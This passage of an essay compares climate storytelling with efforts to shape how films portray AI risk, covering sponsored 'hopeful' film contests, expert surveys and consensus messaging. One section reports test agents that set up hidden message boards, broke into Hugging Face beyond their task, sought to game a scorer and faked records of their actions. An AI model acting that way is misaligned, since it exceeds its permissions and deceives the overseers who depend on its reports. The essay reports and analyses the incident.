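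Critics who want more attention to present harms also think stories matter. Timnit Gebru, who studies bias in AI, said in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* that pop culture has "huge power" to shape people's thinking. The documentary *Ghost in the Machine* comes from this camp. According to Sundance Institute's *“Ghost in the Machine” Is a Documentary*, the film draws on more than 30 experts, including the linguist Emily M. Bender, to trace where today's AI came from, and its director calls it urgent.

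Fiction could do the same on a smaller scale. A writer might follow a courier whose pay is set by an app, or a mother who loses her benefits because a scoring system marked her as a likely fraud, and then the official who bought the system and cannot explain it. Good Energy's methods suit stories like these better than stories about catastrophe, because the harm falls on people much like the characters, needs no invented technology, and can be explained in a line of dialogue. The climate campaigner who advised AI safety groups also recommended focusing on everyday harms, but as a way to get people to care about the larger danger. Kayser-Bril thinks attention to the larger danger keeps people from dealing with everyday harms.

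### Hopeful stories and the people who pay for them

Javorsky and her colleagues want to replace the Terminator with other visions of AI. Besides the Blue Sky contest, the Future of Life Institute ran a Worldbuilding Competition in which teams imagined futures with friendly AI. In one, a central AI system shares out goods fairly, and in another, AI programs argue for peace. Scientific American adds another argument for hope, citing Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers who found that people who expect a chatbot to be manipulative set off a hostile exchange in which it behaves as they expected. Gloomy fiction might therefore make AI slightly worse to deal with, though a hostile chatbot conversation is far less serious than a catastrophe.

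Hopeful stories can include things going wrong. Existential Hope, a project that promotes positive visions of the future, offers $10,000 for the best short video, image or thread about a realistic future worth wanting. It suggests humanity overcoming a big risk as a subject, and its judges consider whether the vision is possible as well as optimistic. A film about people who notice a misaligned system in time and stop it would qualify, and would also satisfy most supporters of portrayal correction.

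Much more money has come from technology companies. In April 2025 Google announced AI on Screen, an 18-month programme of short films with Range Media Partners, a Hollywood management and production company. Google wanted stories about "the complex relationship between humanity and AI", including its emotional and ethical dilemmas, and hoped to turn some of the shorts into features. According to a Los Angeles Times report quoted on Slashdot, the filmmakers would not use AI to make the films, and Mira Lane, Google's vice president for technology and society, said the company would not push its products in them.

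*Sweetwater*, the first to appear, was directed by Michael Keaton from a script by his son, Sean Douglas. Keaton plays a celebrity's son who visits his childhood home and meets a hologram of his dead mother, played by Kyra Sedgwick. Google's *AI on Screen premiere* describes it as a moving story about grief and says film can start conversations about "generative ghosts", or AI versions of the dead. A second film, *Lucid*, does not sound much like an advertisement. It is about a couple who try to escape their suffocating lives with a device that lets them share dreams.

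The Future Vision XPRIZE, which opened in March 2026, asked more explicitly for hopeful films about technology. Peter Diamandis, whose XPRIZE Foundation runs large prize competitions, was tired of doomsday films. "I challenge you to talk about one positive movie about technology", he told Fortune. *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he also asked why anyone would want to live in the future if such films were their only image of it. Entrants had to submit a three-minute trailer or short showing what XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot* calls a "compelling, hopeful vision of humanity's technology-enabled future". The winner would get $2.5 million towards a feature film, plus $100,000. Google, which backed the prize along with Range, asked for an "optimistic, technology-forward future" and mentioned that entrants could use Flow, its AI filmmaking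 tool.

The organisers argue that fiction comes before invention. Moonshots, the event at which the finalists competed, calls the usual ruined cities "a failure of imagination, and an expensive one", arguing that writers describe inventions such as the submarine and the video call decades before anyone builds them. XPRIZE makes the same point with *Star Trek*'s handheld communicators. These examples leave out the inventions that writers imagined and nobody built, and they are an equally good argument for writing warnings. If engineers copy what they see on screen, a film about a well-designed safeguard might be worth more than one about an impressive gadget.

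Diamandis also overstates how bleak the existing films are. According to Hermann, when the German Informatics Society asked Germans in 2019 for the best-known AIs in science fiction, the leading answers included the Terminator, but also Data from *Star Trek*, the droid R2-D2 from *Star Wars* and the talking car from *Knight Rider*. The last three are on the heroes' side. Diamandis offers *Star Trek* as his model, although he told the Observer, in *XPrize’s Peter Diamandis Funds Films to Challenge Hollywood’s Dystopian Narrative*, that he was complaining about the last couple of decades.

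More than 2,500 people or teams entered. The winner, announced in September 2026, was *The Gifted*, by an independent filmmaker who calls himself Jeff Synthesized. An 11-year-old boy uses his late mother's texts, voice and diary to rebuild her as an AI. Mega (2026), in *AI-Made Sci-Fi Project The Gifted Wins $2.5M Future Vision XPRIZE*, says that the AI then begins to affect the world in unexpected ways. A summary of Google's announcement, *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026), gives a more cheerful description, in which something emerges across the town's networks and quietly cares for the whole community. A film about misalignment could just as easily open with a child building a system that spreads through a town's networks and acts on people's behalf without asking them, and the plot would hardly have to change until somebody tried to turn the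 system off.

Critics call all this publicity. Newcombe, in *Google Is Getting Into the Movie Business to Produce Pro-Tech Propaganda*, describes 100 Zeros, the wider venture between Google and Range, as an attempt to improve Google's image, especially among young people. She found that Lane's LinkedIn page described her work as helping Google to "combat a deluge of dystopian narratives". The Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood isn’t ready for AI. These people are diving in anyway* (2025) presents the shorts as part of an effort to overcome AI's "massive public relations problem". Film Stories' *Google launches ‘AI on screen’ initiative* reports that Sean Douglas said Google wanted stories that were "not doomsday tales about AI". XPRIZE (2026) announced that Lane would be one of the judges for a competition that Google was supporting.

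A sponsor's interest in a subject doesn't by itself discredit what it asks of writers. Environmental groups paid for Good Energy, and groups like the Sierra Club aren't neutral about coal. But Google sells the technology its films are about, and its request for no doomsday tales rules out a possible answer before any writer has started. A climate adviser funded by an oil company who asked only for hopeful stories about petrol would struggle to be taken seriously. The Stanford workshop had no commercial motive, but its rule that no scene could present AI as a threat also ruled out an answer in advance.

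*Sweetwater* seems to have achieved little as publicity. Book and Film Globe's *Google's AI Oscar-Bait* calls it "AI agitprop", but also describes it as a sentimental family story in which the AI is mostly a convenient plot device. The film missed the Oscar shortlist in December 2025 and there were then no plans to stream it, so very few people can have seen it and changed their minds about AI.

### What each case would ask of a writer

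| Case | Request to a writer | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Climate approach | Bring AI catastrophe into more scripts, from a worried remark to a whole plot | Viewers rarely meet the subject, and repeated mentions make concern seem normal |
| Portrayal correction | Keep the dangerous AI, but let it do harm without hatred or consciousness | The familiar story misleads people, and experts can supply a better one |
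| Present harms | Write about surveillance, discrimination and the people and companies responsible | Attention to catastrophe comes at the expense of these harms |
| Hopeful stories | Show people living well with AI | Dark stories dominate, and they affect what people build and expect |

A single script could meet more than one of these requests. The hospital story corrects the usual portrayal and shows a harm close to present ones, and it could end well. Advocates with a limited budget still have to choose, and the choice depends on facts that most of them assume, such as how often AI already appears on screen, how often it is conscious and hostile when it does, and whether what audiences see affects how they think about real AI. Nearly everyone here believes that it does. Correcting the portrayal also requires enough agreement among experts for an adviser to say what the correct version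 is. The dispute with Kayser-Bril depends on whether fear of catastrophe reduces concern about present harms, and on whether viewers can recognise those harms in their own lives.

Writers also have their own interests. Wong and Lee (2025), in *Google-Backed Film Presents a Softer AI*, mention Hollywood's fears about copyright, pay and competition from AI for actors' and writers' work. A writer who expects AI to take their job may be glad to write a villainous AI company, and suspicious of advice about AI from anyone funded by an AI company.

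## Whether experts agree, and what advisers can tell writers

Nearly all climate scientists would tell a screenwriter that people are warming the planet, but AI researchers would disagree about whether AI could kill everyone. Of the differences that weaken arguments from one subject to the other, this is the one people raise most readily. The difference is real, but smaller than a comparison of headline figures suggests.

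### What climate scientists agree on

Climate scientists agree that human activity is causing global warming. In *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, Cook and colleagues (2013) had volunteers read the abstracts of 11,944 papers published between 1991 and 2011. About two-thirds took no position on the cause of warming. Of those that did, 97.1% endorsed human causation, which is the source of the famous 97% figure. Scientists seldom use an abstract to restate what their readers already accept, which weakens critics' objection that most of the abstracts took no position. When Cook and colleagues asked authors to rate their own full papers, only about a third of the papers took no position, and 97.2% of the rest endorsed human causation.

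Later counts came out higher. Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021) took a random sample of 3,000 climate papers published since 2012 and found four that were sceptical. Myers and colleagues (2021) surveyed 2,780 Earth scientists, and 91% said the planet was warming mostly because of human activity. Among confirmed climate experts who had published at least 20 papers on climate change in five years, the figure was 100%. Agreement rose with expertise, as one would expect if it comes from the evidence.

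Climate scientists agree much less about how bad things will get. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, judged that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C. A year later it declined to give a range for the economic damage because published estimates were so far apart and so hard to compare. In 2024, 380 senior IPCC authors told the Guardian how much warming they expected this century. Almost half expected at least 3°C, and 6% thought the world would stay within 1.5°C.

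AI catastrophe is a forecast, so expert agreement about it should be compared with agreement about future climate damage, not with the 97% agreement about warming that has already happened. Disagreement about AI then looks less unusual, though the two fields still differ. Climate scientists who disagree about the year 2100 share the same physics and expect change in the same direction, while some AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at zero.

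### What the newest surveys of AI experts found

The most useful recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks computer scientists, economists and other specialists for forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a round from May and June 2026 in which the experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of all people die within five years. In a scenario where progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In a scenario where progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median estimates were 1%, 5% and 10% for the same years.

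These numbers leave out a future in which AI permanently takes control from humanity but kills few people, which many researchers would also call a catastrophe. They are also medians, which don't show how widely forecasts vary. The forecasters disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would frighten governments into acting before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. When the panel began, Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported that experts expected large effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about their speed. The institute revised that report after readers noticed that one question had asked panellists to predict other people's judgements rather than estimate how likely something was.

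A second panel gave much higher estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. Each expert rated the risks they knew about. The panel estimated that 18 of 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments took no new precautions. For misalignment, the estimate was about 17% without new precautions and 9% with practical, affordable ones.

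If an advocate told a writer that experts see a 17% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI within five years, the statement would be true, but the writer would almost certainly misunderstand it. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina would qualify because it cost more than $100 billion. The LEAP threshold is about 800 million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues say that their lenient definition makes the two kinds of forecast hard to compare. They also found little agreement on what to worry about. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most popular choice when panel members picked their top three concerns, but only 26.8% included them.

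*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. The survey asked 4,260 people who had published AI papers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, and a further 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. On a separate question, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

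The question about the greatest worry measures priorities, though. Somebody can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which they see every day. The answers are also from June and July 2024, before AI agents could do a day's skilled work without help. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. People can want that for many reasons, from jobs to extinction, so the result is better evidence of unease than of a shared forecast.

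The best figures on how widely experts disagree come from a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 people answered. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the question treated researchers as people with special access to the future and left no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* made a similar complaint about the survey's framing. Both criticisms are reasons to doubt the 5% figure, but they do less to explain the spread, since everyone was answering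 the same question.

The other document from that year that advocates often cite is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, which showed that serious people were worried. But the signatures don't show what share of researchers agreed, because nobody knows how many read the sentence and declined to sign.

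### Who counts as an expert

Myers and colleagues could rank climate scientists by how much they had published on climate change. Nobody has an equally good ranking for AI catastrophe, because judging the risk takes several kinds of knowledge and few people have all of them. Machine learning researchers know how the systems work, but most have never studied how a company or an army loses control of something. Safety researchers have studied that, but many chose the field because they were already worried. Employees of the leading AI companies see the newest systems first, but often own shares in those companies. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, have earned some trust on elections and wars, but nobody has a comparable record on human extinction.

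Expert opinion on AI risk depends on who counts as an expert. Kauk notes that superforecasters and specialists have differed by roughly a factor of ten in their estimates of the risk. The UCL team led by O'Donovan drew its sample from anyone who had written a recent AI paper, including social scientists and people who only apply AI in other sciences. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, although a handful of companies build the most advanced systems. O'Donovan and colleagues would not see this as a flaw, because they distrust assessments from anyone with a financial stake and cite work in the sociology of technology suggesting that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed.

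Experts also disagree about the more basic question of how AI will develop. When the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed 350 experts, 46% expected only a few states or other groups to be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, while 54% expected dozens to be able to. Hardly anyone chose an answer in between. CFR suspects that one camp expects progress to keep depending on enormous computing power, while the other expects breakthroughs to make advanced AI cheap to build. A thriller based on an average of the two views would depict a future that neither camp expects.

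On climate, experts are generally more worried than the public, and campaigners want the public to catch up. On AI, experts can be less worried. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to judge 71 short scenarios, such as AI creating many jobs or coming to consider humans a threat. The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public did. But on one narrower question, experts on the LEAP panel thought harm more likely than the public did. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, against 35% for the public. An advocate who wants audiences to think more like the experts would therefore have to specify which experts and which question they mean.

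### Warnings from inside the laboratories

People who build the most advanced systems were much more alarmed in late 2026 than the panel medians suggest. Jacob Coxon, who resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in early September, claimed that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone by the end of the decade (Cheng 2026, *‘Will AI Kill Us All?’ Is the Wrong Question to Ask*). *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that a safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance above 10% within ten years. Paul Christiano, who had earlier warned about influence-seeking AI, now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or higher, which he called "ridiculously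 high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

More senior people spoke about control and avoided percentages. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thought no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, wrote that a genuine loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned in a statement that AI research done by AI could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. He added that companies and countries under competitive pressure might need a way to buy time.

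Kayser-Bril's suspicion that talk of extinction suits the companies fits some of these warnings better than others. It fits general warnings that have no consequences. It fits less well with Coxon, who gave up his job, or with a chief scientist who says his own field isn't ready to continue at full speed, a statement regulators can use. But all of these people chose to speak, and several work on safety, so a dozen public warnings don't show what their silent colleagues believe. People also use 10% as a round number to mean "far too high", so its recurrence at two companies doesn't amount to two measurements.

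A writer who heard only from these people would miss a serious opposing view. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They think people and organisations change slowly, and that this will determine how fast AI affects the world more than AI's capabilities will. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where a computer can check the answer, at which it excels, and its performance on open-ended ones. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. They mainly recommend making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence.

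These sceptics of AI catastrophe differ from climate deniers in that they accept the evidence about what AI can do and disagree about what it implies. Much of what they recommend would also help in a catastrophe. An adviser who treated them as the equivalent of scientists who say what oil companies want would misinform the writer.

### Consensus messaging

Consensus messaging means telling people what share of experts agree on a claim to change what they believe. It became popular among climate campaigners because most people underestimate how much scientists agree. Campaigners expect that someone who thinks scientists are evenly split, and then learns the real figure, will become more confident that climate change is real, then more worried, and then more willing to support action.

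Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) ran the largest international test of the idea, in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. Some of their 10,527 participants read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. A typical participant who read this gave a higher estimate of scientific agreement than about 68% of those who didn't, where 50% would mean no effect. The equivalent figure for belief in climate change itself was only 52 to 54%. Worry rose by about as little, and the message did not directly increase support for public action.

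Some participants read a longer message, which added that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis, but it did no better than the short one. This is discouraging for anyone looking for a persuasive percentage to cite about AI, because "crisis" is a judgement about severity, as AI catastrophe is, and citing a large majority who held that judgement added nothing. The small effects on belief were still useful to climate campaigns, since the message costs almost nothing and worked best on people who knew least about the consensus, including many on the political right.

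AI advocates have no figure that shows expert consensus about the risk. "Half of AI researchers put the risk at 5% or more" is roughly true of the 2023 survey, but it also implies that the other half put it at 5% or less. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) found in an experiment with Americans that even modest scientific dissent lowered support for environmental policy, so publicizing the split among AI researchers could easily backfire. The figure that comes closest to a consensus in the recent surveys is the 87% of researchers who think AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, which opponents of regulation could use.

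Some advocates claim a consensus anyway. A treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), asserts a "broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat. Its evidence includes the 2023 statement and a survey in which 38% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if someone builds AI that outperforms humans at everything. The word "significant" is defensible, because a 5% chance of extinction is significant. But 38% is a minority, and a screenwriter who heard "broad consensus" would imagine something like 97%.

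Being unable to cite an expert consensus matters less in screenwriting than in an advertising campaign. Joyner wanted characters to worry about a heat wave, not to recite scientists' views, and characters can worry about AI without a survey showing that experts agree. The lack of agreement does the most harm earlier, when the writer is deciding whether to trust the adviser.

### What an honest adviser could say

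An adviser could start by telling the writer that the experts disagree, and by how much, because writers know how to use disagreement between well-informed people. For example, two colleagues at an AI company might discuss the same test result over lunch, one thinking there is a 1% chance that their work ends in disaster and the other thinking 30%, and then both go back to their desks. This scene would be accurate whoever turns out to be right. Good Energy's library of experts could have an AI version, but it would have to introduce writers to people like Narayanan as well as people like Christiano.

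Writers who do their own research with a chatbot will get a misleading impression of agreement. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 AI models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The human researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 70%. The models named loss of control as the most likely cause in 88% of their answers. Kauk thinks they are probably repeating an average of what people have written, since 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Checking an adviser's claims against three different chatbots therefore does not give a writer three independent opinions.

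An adviser could also leave probabilities aside and explain a mechanism. They don't need a survey to explain why the hospital system shortens its waiting list by removing patients. Any engineer can follow the explanation, and a sceptic can accept it while doubting that such a system will ever get control of an army. This is probably the closest AI equivalent to the claim that humans are warming the climate, because people can check now how the systems behave, and researchers who disagree about extinction can mostly agree on it. It also helps to cite real cases, such as the Hugging Face break-in, after which, Axios reports, OpenAI paused parts of its work on its most advanced models.

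An adviser can go a step further and make a conditional claim, saying what would follow if certain things were true instead of saying that AI will probably kill people. In the LEAP forecasts, for example, the median expert thinks a catastrophe by 2050 is about five times as likely if AI progress is rapid as if it is slow. Films work the same way. An audience will accept a premise in the first ten minutes, such as a company that has built a system better than its own engineers, and then expect the consequences to follow sensibly. The adviser's job is to make sure that they do, which requires far less agreement among experts than defending the premise as a prediction.

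Viewers may forget the condition in a conditional warning and leave the cinema convinced that disaster is coming, which the adviser never said. Climate advisers face a milder version of this problem, because a flood on screen exaggerates something that is really happening. An AI adviser can ask for a line in which a sensible character doubts that disaster is coming, though the director may cut it.

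### Starting before the experts agree

Climate campaigners were already at work 25 years before Cook and colleagues published the 97% consensus figure in 2013. On 23 June 1988 James Hansen, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, told a Senate committee he was 99% confident that the planet's warming was not natural variation. Many of his colleagues thought he had gone too far. In its first report, two years later, the IPCC said that scientists were unlikely to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally for another decade or more. The panel did not report a "discernible human influence" on the climate until 1995.

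Hansen's 1988 testimony shows that public warning can come before consensus, which is a good argument that AI advocates need not wait for agreement. It is a weaker guide to storytelling. Scientists in 1988 already agreed that carbon dioxide traps heat, an effect Svante Arrhenius had modelled in 1896, and were arguing about whether the warming had become visible yet. AI researchers are still arguing about whether the equivalent of the greenhouse effect would operate at full scale. Good Energy started in 2019, long after the argument among climate scientists was over, and nobody has tried the climate approach to screenwriting on a subject where experts still disagree this much.

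Another reply is that concern doesn't require agreement, because a small chance of an enormous loss can be worth preventing. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at zero and another puts it at 10%. A listener who has no idea which to believe, and so trusts them equally, would estimate 5%. The disagreement makes the listener less certain, but it doesn't bring the estimate close to zero.

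The tenth of the world's population in the LEAP definition is about 820 million people. At the median expert's estimate of 1% by 2050 if progress is slow, the expected loss is 8.2 million lives. At the 5% estimate for rapid progress, it is 41 million. A precaution that reduced the risk from 5% to 4% would save 8.2 million lives on average, about as many as are lost on the world's roads in seven years. For someone who thinks the true risk is one in a million, but allows a 1% chance that the 5% estimate is right, the expected loss is still roughly 410,000 lives.

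That last step should make people uneasy as well as concerned, because it gives the highest estimates a great deal of influence. They are also why the mean in the 2023 survey was three times the median. If the probability were one in a million, the expected loss would be 820 lives, and most people would reasonably worry about something else. So the argument works only if a probability of one per cent or so is credible, which is part of what experts disagree about. It also leaves out the harm that precautions could do, such as delaying a cancer drug by slowing AI research. But it does show that a writer can think the catastrophe worth a story without believing it will happen, just as most people who insure a house don't expect it to burn down.

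### The temptation to sound certain

*Merchants of Certainty*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, argues that climate campaigners once treated uncertainty as a reason to act, then stopped. The economist William Nordhaus called his book *The Climate Casino* because nobody knows exactly how dangerous three or four degrees of warming would be, and that uncertainty is a reason to hedge. According to the essay, after the treaties of the 1990s failed to cut emissions, advocates began to present climate change as a known catastrophe with fixed thresholds. Hansen persuaded the activist Bill McKibben to campaign for a limit of 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide, although nothing in particular happens at that level. In 2018 a headline said the world had 12 years to limit a "climate change catastrophe", but the IPCC had only estimated when it would become too late to keep warming within 1.5°C.

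Researchers contributed too, because thousands of papers a year rely on a scenario called RCP8.5, which many of them treated as business as usual even though it assumes that each person will use about six times as much coal by 2100. The essay criticizes studies that link single disasters to climate change just as harshly, but it goes too far when it objects that an Indian heat wave "30 times more likely" because of climate change was only about one degree hotter. Both figures can be right, because a small shift in the average makes extremes far more common. A good adviser would give a writer both figures.

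Asterisk's essay concedes that the certainty arguably worked, since President Biden adopted the 1.5°C target and signed large climate investments into law. But it also describes drawbacks. A fixed deadline favoured technologies that were ready to buy over ones that needed more research, and "denier", once a word for people who rejected the science, was extended to people who merely preferred nuclear power.

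Exaggeration is riskier for AI advocates than for climate campaigners, because experts agree less about AI catastrophe. A climate campaigner who exaggerated a deadline could fall back on the 97% consensus and still be right about the main point. An AI adviser who tells a writers' room that the experts expect extinction has no similar consensus to fall back on, and any writer in the room can call an AI professor who disagrees. The writer may then also stop believing what the adviser said about the hospital and its waiting list, even though it was true.

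## Harms people can see and choices viewers can make

Writers can put climate change into almost any story set today because it already disrupts daily life. Warner, in *The climate films shaping society*, describes an episode of *Grey's Anatomy*, a hospital drama set in Seattle, in which the air conditioning fails during a heat wave and surgeons have to rush their operations. One doctor remarks that the system wasn't built to be pushed so hard, another replies that the Earth wasn't either, and the episode carries on. AI catastrophe has never happened, so it can't be part of the background in a story set today. Such a story can only show a possible early sign of it, and viewers then have to believe that the sign means something.

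### How scientists link a heat wave to climate change

Event attribution is the study of how far climate change altered the odds or severity of a particular weather event. In an early example from 2004, Peter Stott, Dáithí Stone and Myles Allen concluded that human influence had very probably at least doubled the risk of a summer as hot as Europe's in 2003. Researchers first define the event, for instance as the average temperature of a region over its three hottest days. They then use weather records and climate models to estimate the yearly chance of such heat in today's climate, p₁, and in a climate without the greenhouse gases that people have added, p₀. If p₁ is 1 in 20 and p₀ is 1 in 200, warming has made the event ten times as likely, and it accounts for 1 − p₀/p₁, or 90%, of the risk.

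Seattle had a heat wave like this a few months before the *Grey's Anatomy* episode, and the temperature reached 42°C on 28 June 2021. World Weather Attribution, a group of climate scientists who analyse extreme weather soon after it happens, estimated that human-caused warming made the heat across the region at least 150 times more likely and about 2°C hotter. The scientists warned that these figures were very uncertain because the temperatures were so far above all earlier records. Still, a character who blames climate change for a heat wave like Seattle's has good evidence. Attribution is less reliable for droughts, and scientists can say little about the effect of warming on hailstorms.

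The method works because scientists have long weather records and models built on well-tested physics, and because the cause has already happened. Its results are also relevant to the future, since the gases that made one heat wave worse will keep making later ones worse.

Nobody has a comparable way to link a present AI failure to a future catastrophe. AI researchers can run a system thousands of times, change one instruction, and see whether it still misbehaves, whereas climate scientists can rerun the summer of 2021 only in a model. These experiments show what caused a failure, but not how much the failure raises the chance of a catastrophe, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count and no tested theory of when small failures grow into large ones. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) probably comes closest. It proposes mechanisms by which existing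 AI could worsen other threats to humanity, but leaves estimates of their likelihood to future work.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Until recently, a screenwriter looking for a real example of AI escaping control would have found mostly laboratory demonstrations. The strongest candidate now is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with help from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a stranger account than the first news reports did.

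OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI systems can exploit known flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone and use only its assigned flaw. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40% of the tasks could not be solved that way. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Within a week, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

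Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about an automated scorer rather than the answers. Agents on the message board had worked out within hours how to generate the answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each one. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers.

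Several details resemble what people worried about misalignment have predicted. Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and nearly all of them went ahead. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help the others. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done, although the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests. At most six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

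OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report, although the investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. Three people spent six days on the premises with about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. It was one of the two AI models that had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it misled them.

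#### A warning or a badly designed test

Many experts first read the break-in as the result of a careless test. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued that OpenAI had built a system for breaking into computers, removed the usual safeguards and failed to contain it, so nobody outside cybersecurity needed to worry. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, compared the break-in to throwing a ball for a dog with the garden gate left open. The dog may come back with a ball from the park, but nobody would say it had gone rogue.

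METR's findings support part of this. The impossible tasks gave agents a reason to cheat, and an enormous number of other agents were running at the same time. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to cooperate in some situations, which might explain why they so readily helped strangers.

Newport and Buckley, however, were writing in July, before METR had reported. Both thought the agents were doing their assigned task, but the instructions had limited each agent to one flaw in one program. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, provided nobody took it to mean malice. The sceptics' main point is that there was no malice, and people who worry about misalignment agree. Those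 people have been saying for years something close to Buckley's conclusion, that capable systems will exploit opportunities people fail to foresee.

People still disagree about whether agents would behave like this outside a hacking test. METR's investigation did not cover that question, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. But researchers told the investigators that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, and agents from other companies have reportedly done the same, so it is hard to blame everything on one bad test. The break-in is good evidence that serious misalignment happens, but much weaker evidence that it will end in catastrophe, because these agents lost their access once Hugging Face cut them off, and many had already stopped when their runs ended.

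The break-in was also nearly invisible. Investigators needed AI to read the record of it, whereas anyone in Seattle could feel the heat in 2021. Scientific American reports that the intruders accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. Hobbhahn thought OpenAI was lucky that the intruders had hit another AI company rather than ordinary people. Newport quotes an Associated Press report that introduced the break-in by recalling that James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, "did warn us".

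By late 2026, people who fear AI catastrophe have examples to point to, so the old complaint that they have none is out of date. These examples still need explaining, though, and the AI harms that people notice without help, such as deepfakes and lost jobs, are mostly not examples of misalignment. Chatbots that harm vulnerable teenagers may be an exception, because families can see the harm and it has the same structure as the larger danger. If a company trains a chatbot to keep people talking, and it keeps a desperate child talking when it should have sent them to a parent or a doctor, it has met its target in a way that nobody at the company wanted.

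### The same hospital with two storylines

For example, a screenwriter could draft two versions of a hospital series, one with a heat wave and one with the AI system that manages the waiting list.

| Scene | What the writer could check it against | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The city reaches 42°C | Seattle in June 2021 | Has happened |
| The heat disables equipment and the hospital postpones operations | Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals in London, whose computer systems failed in the heat of July 2022 | Has happened |
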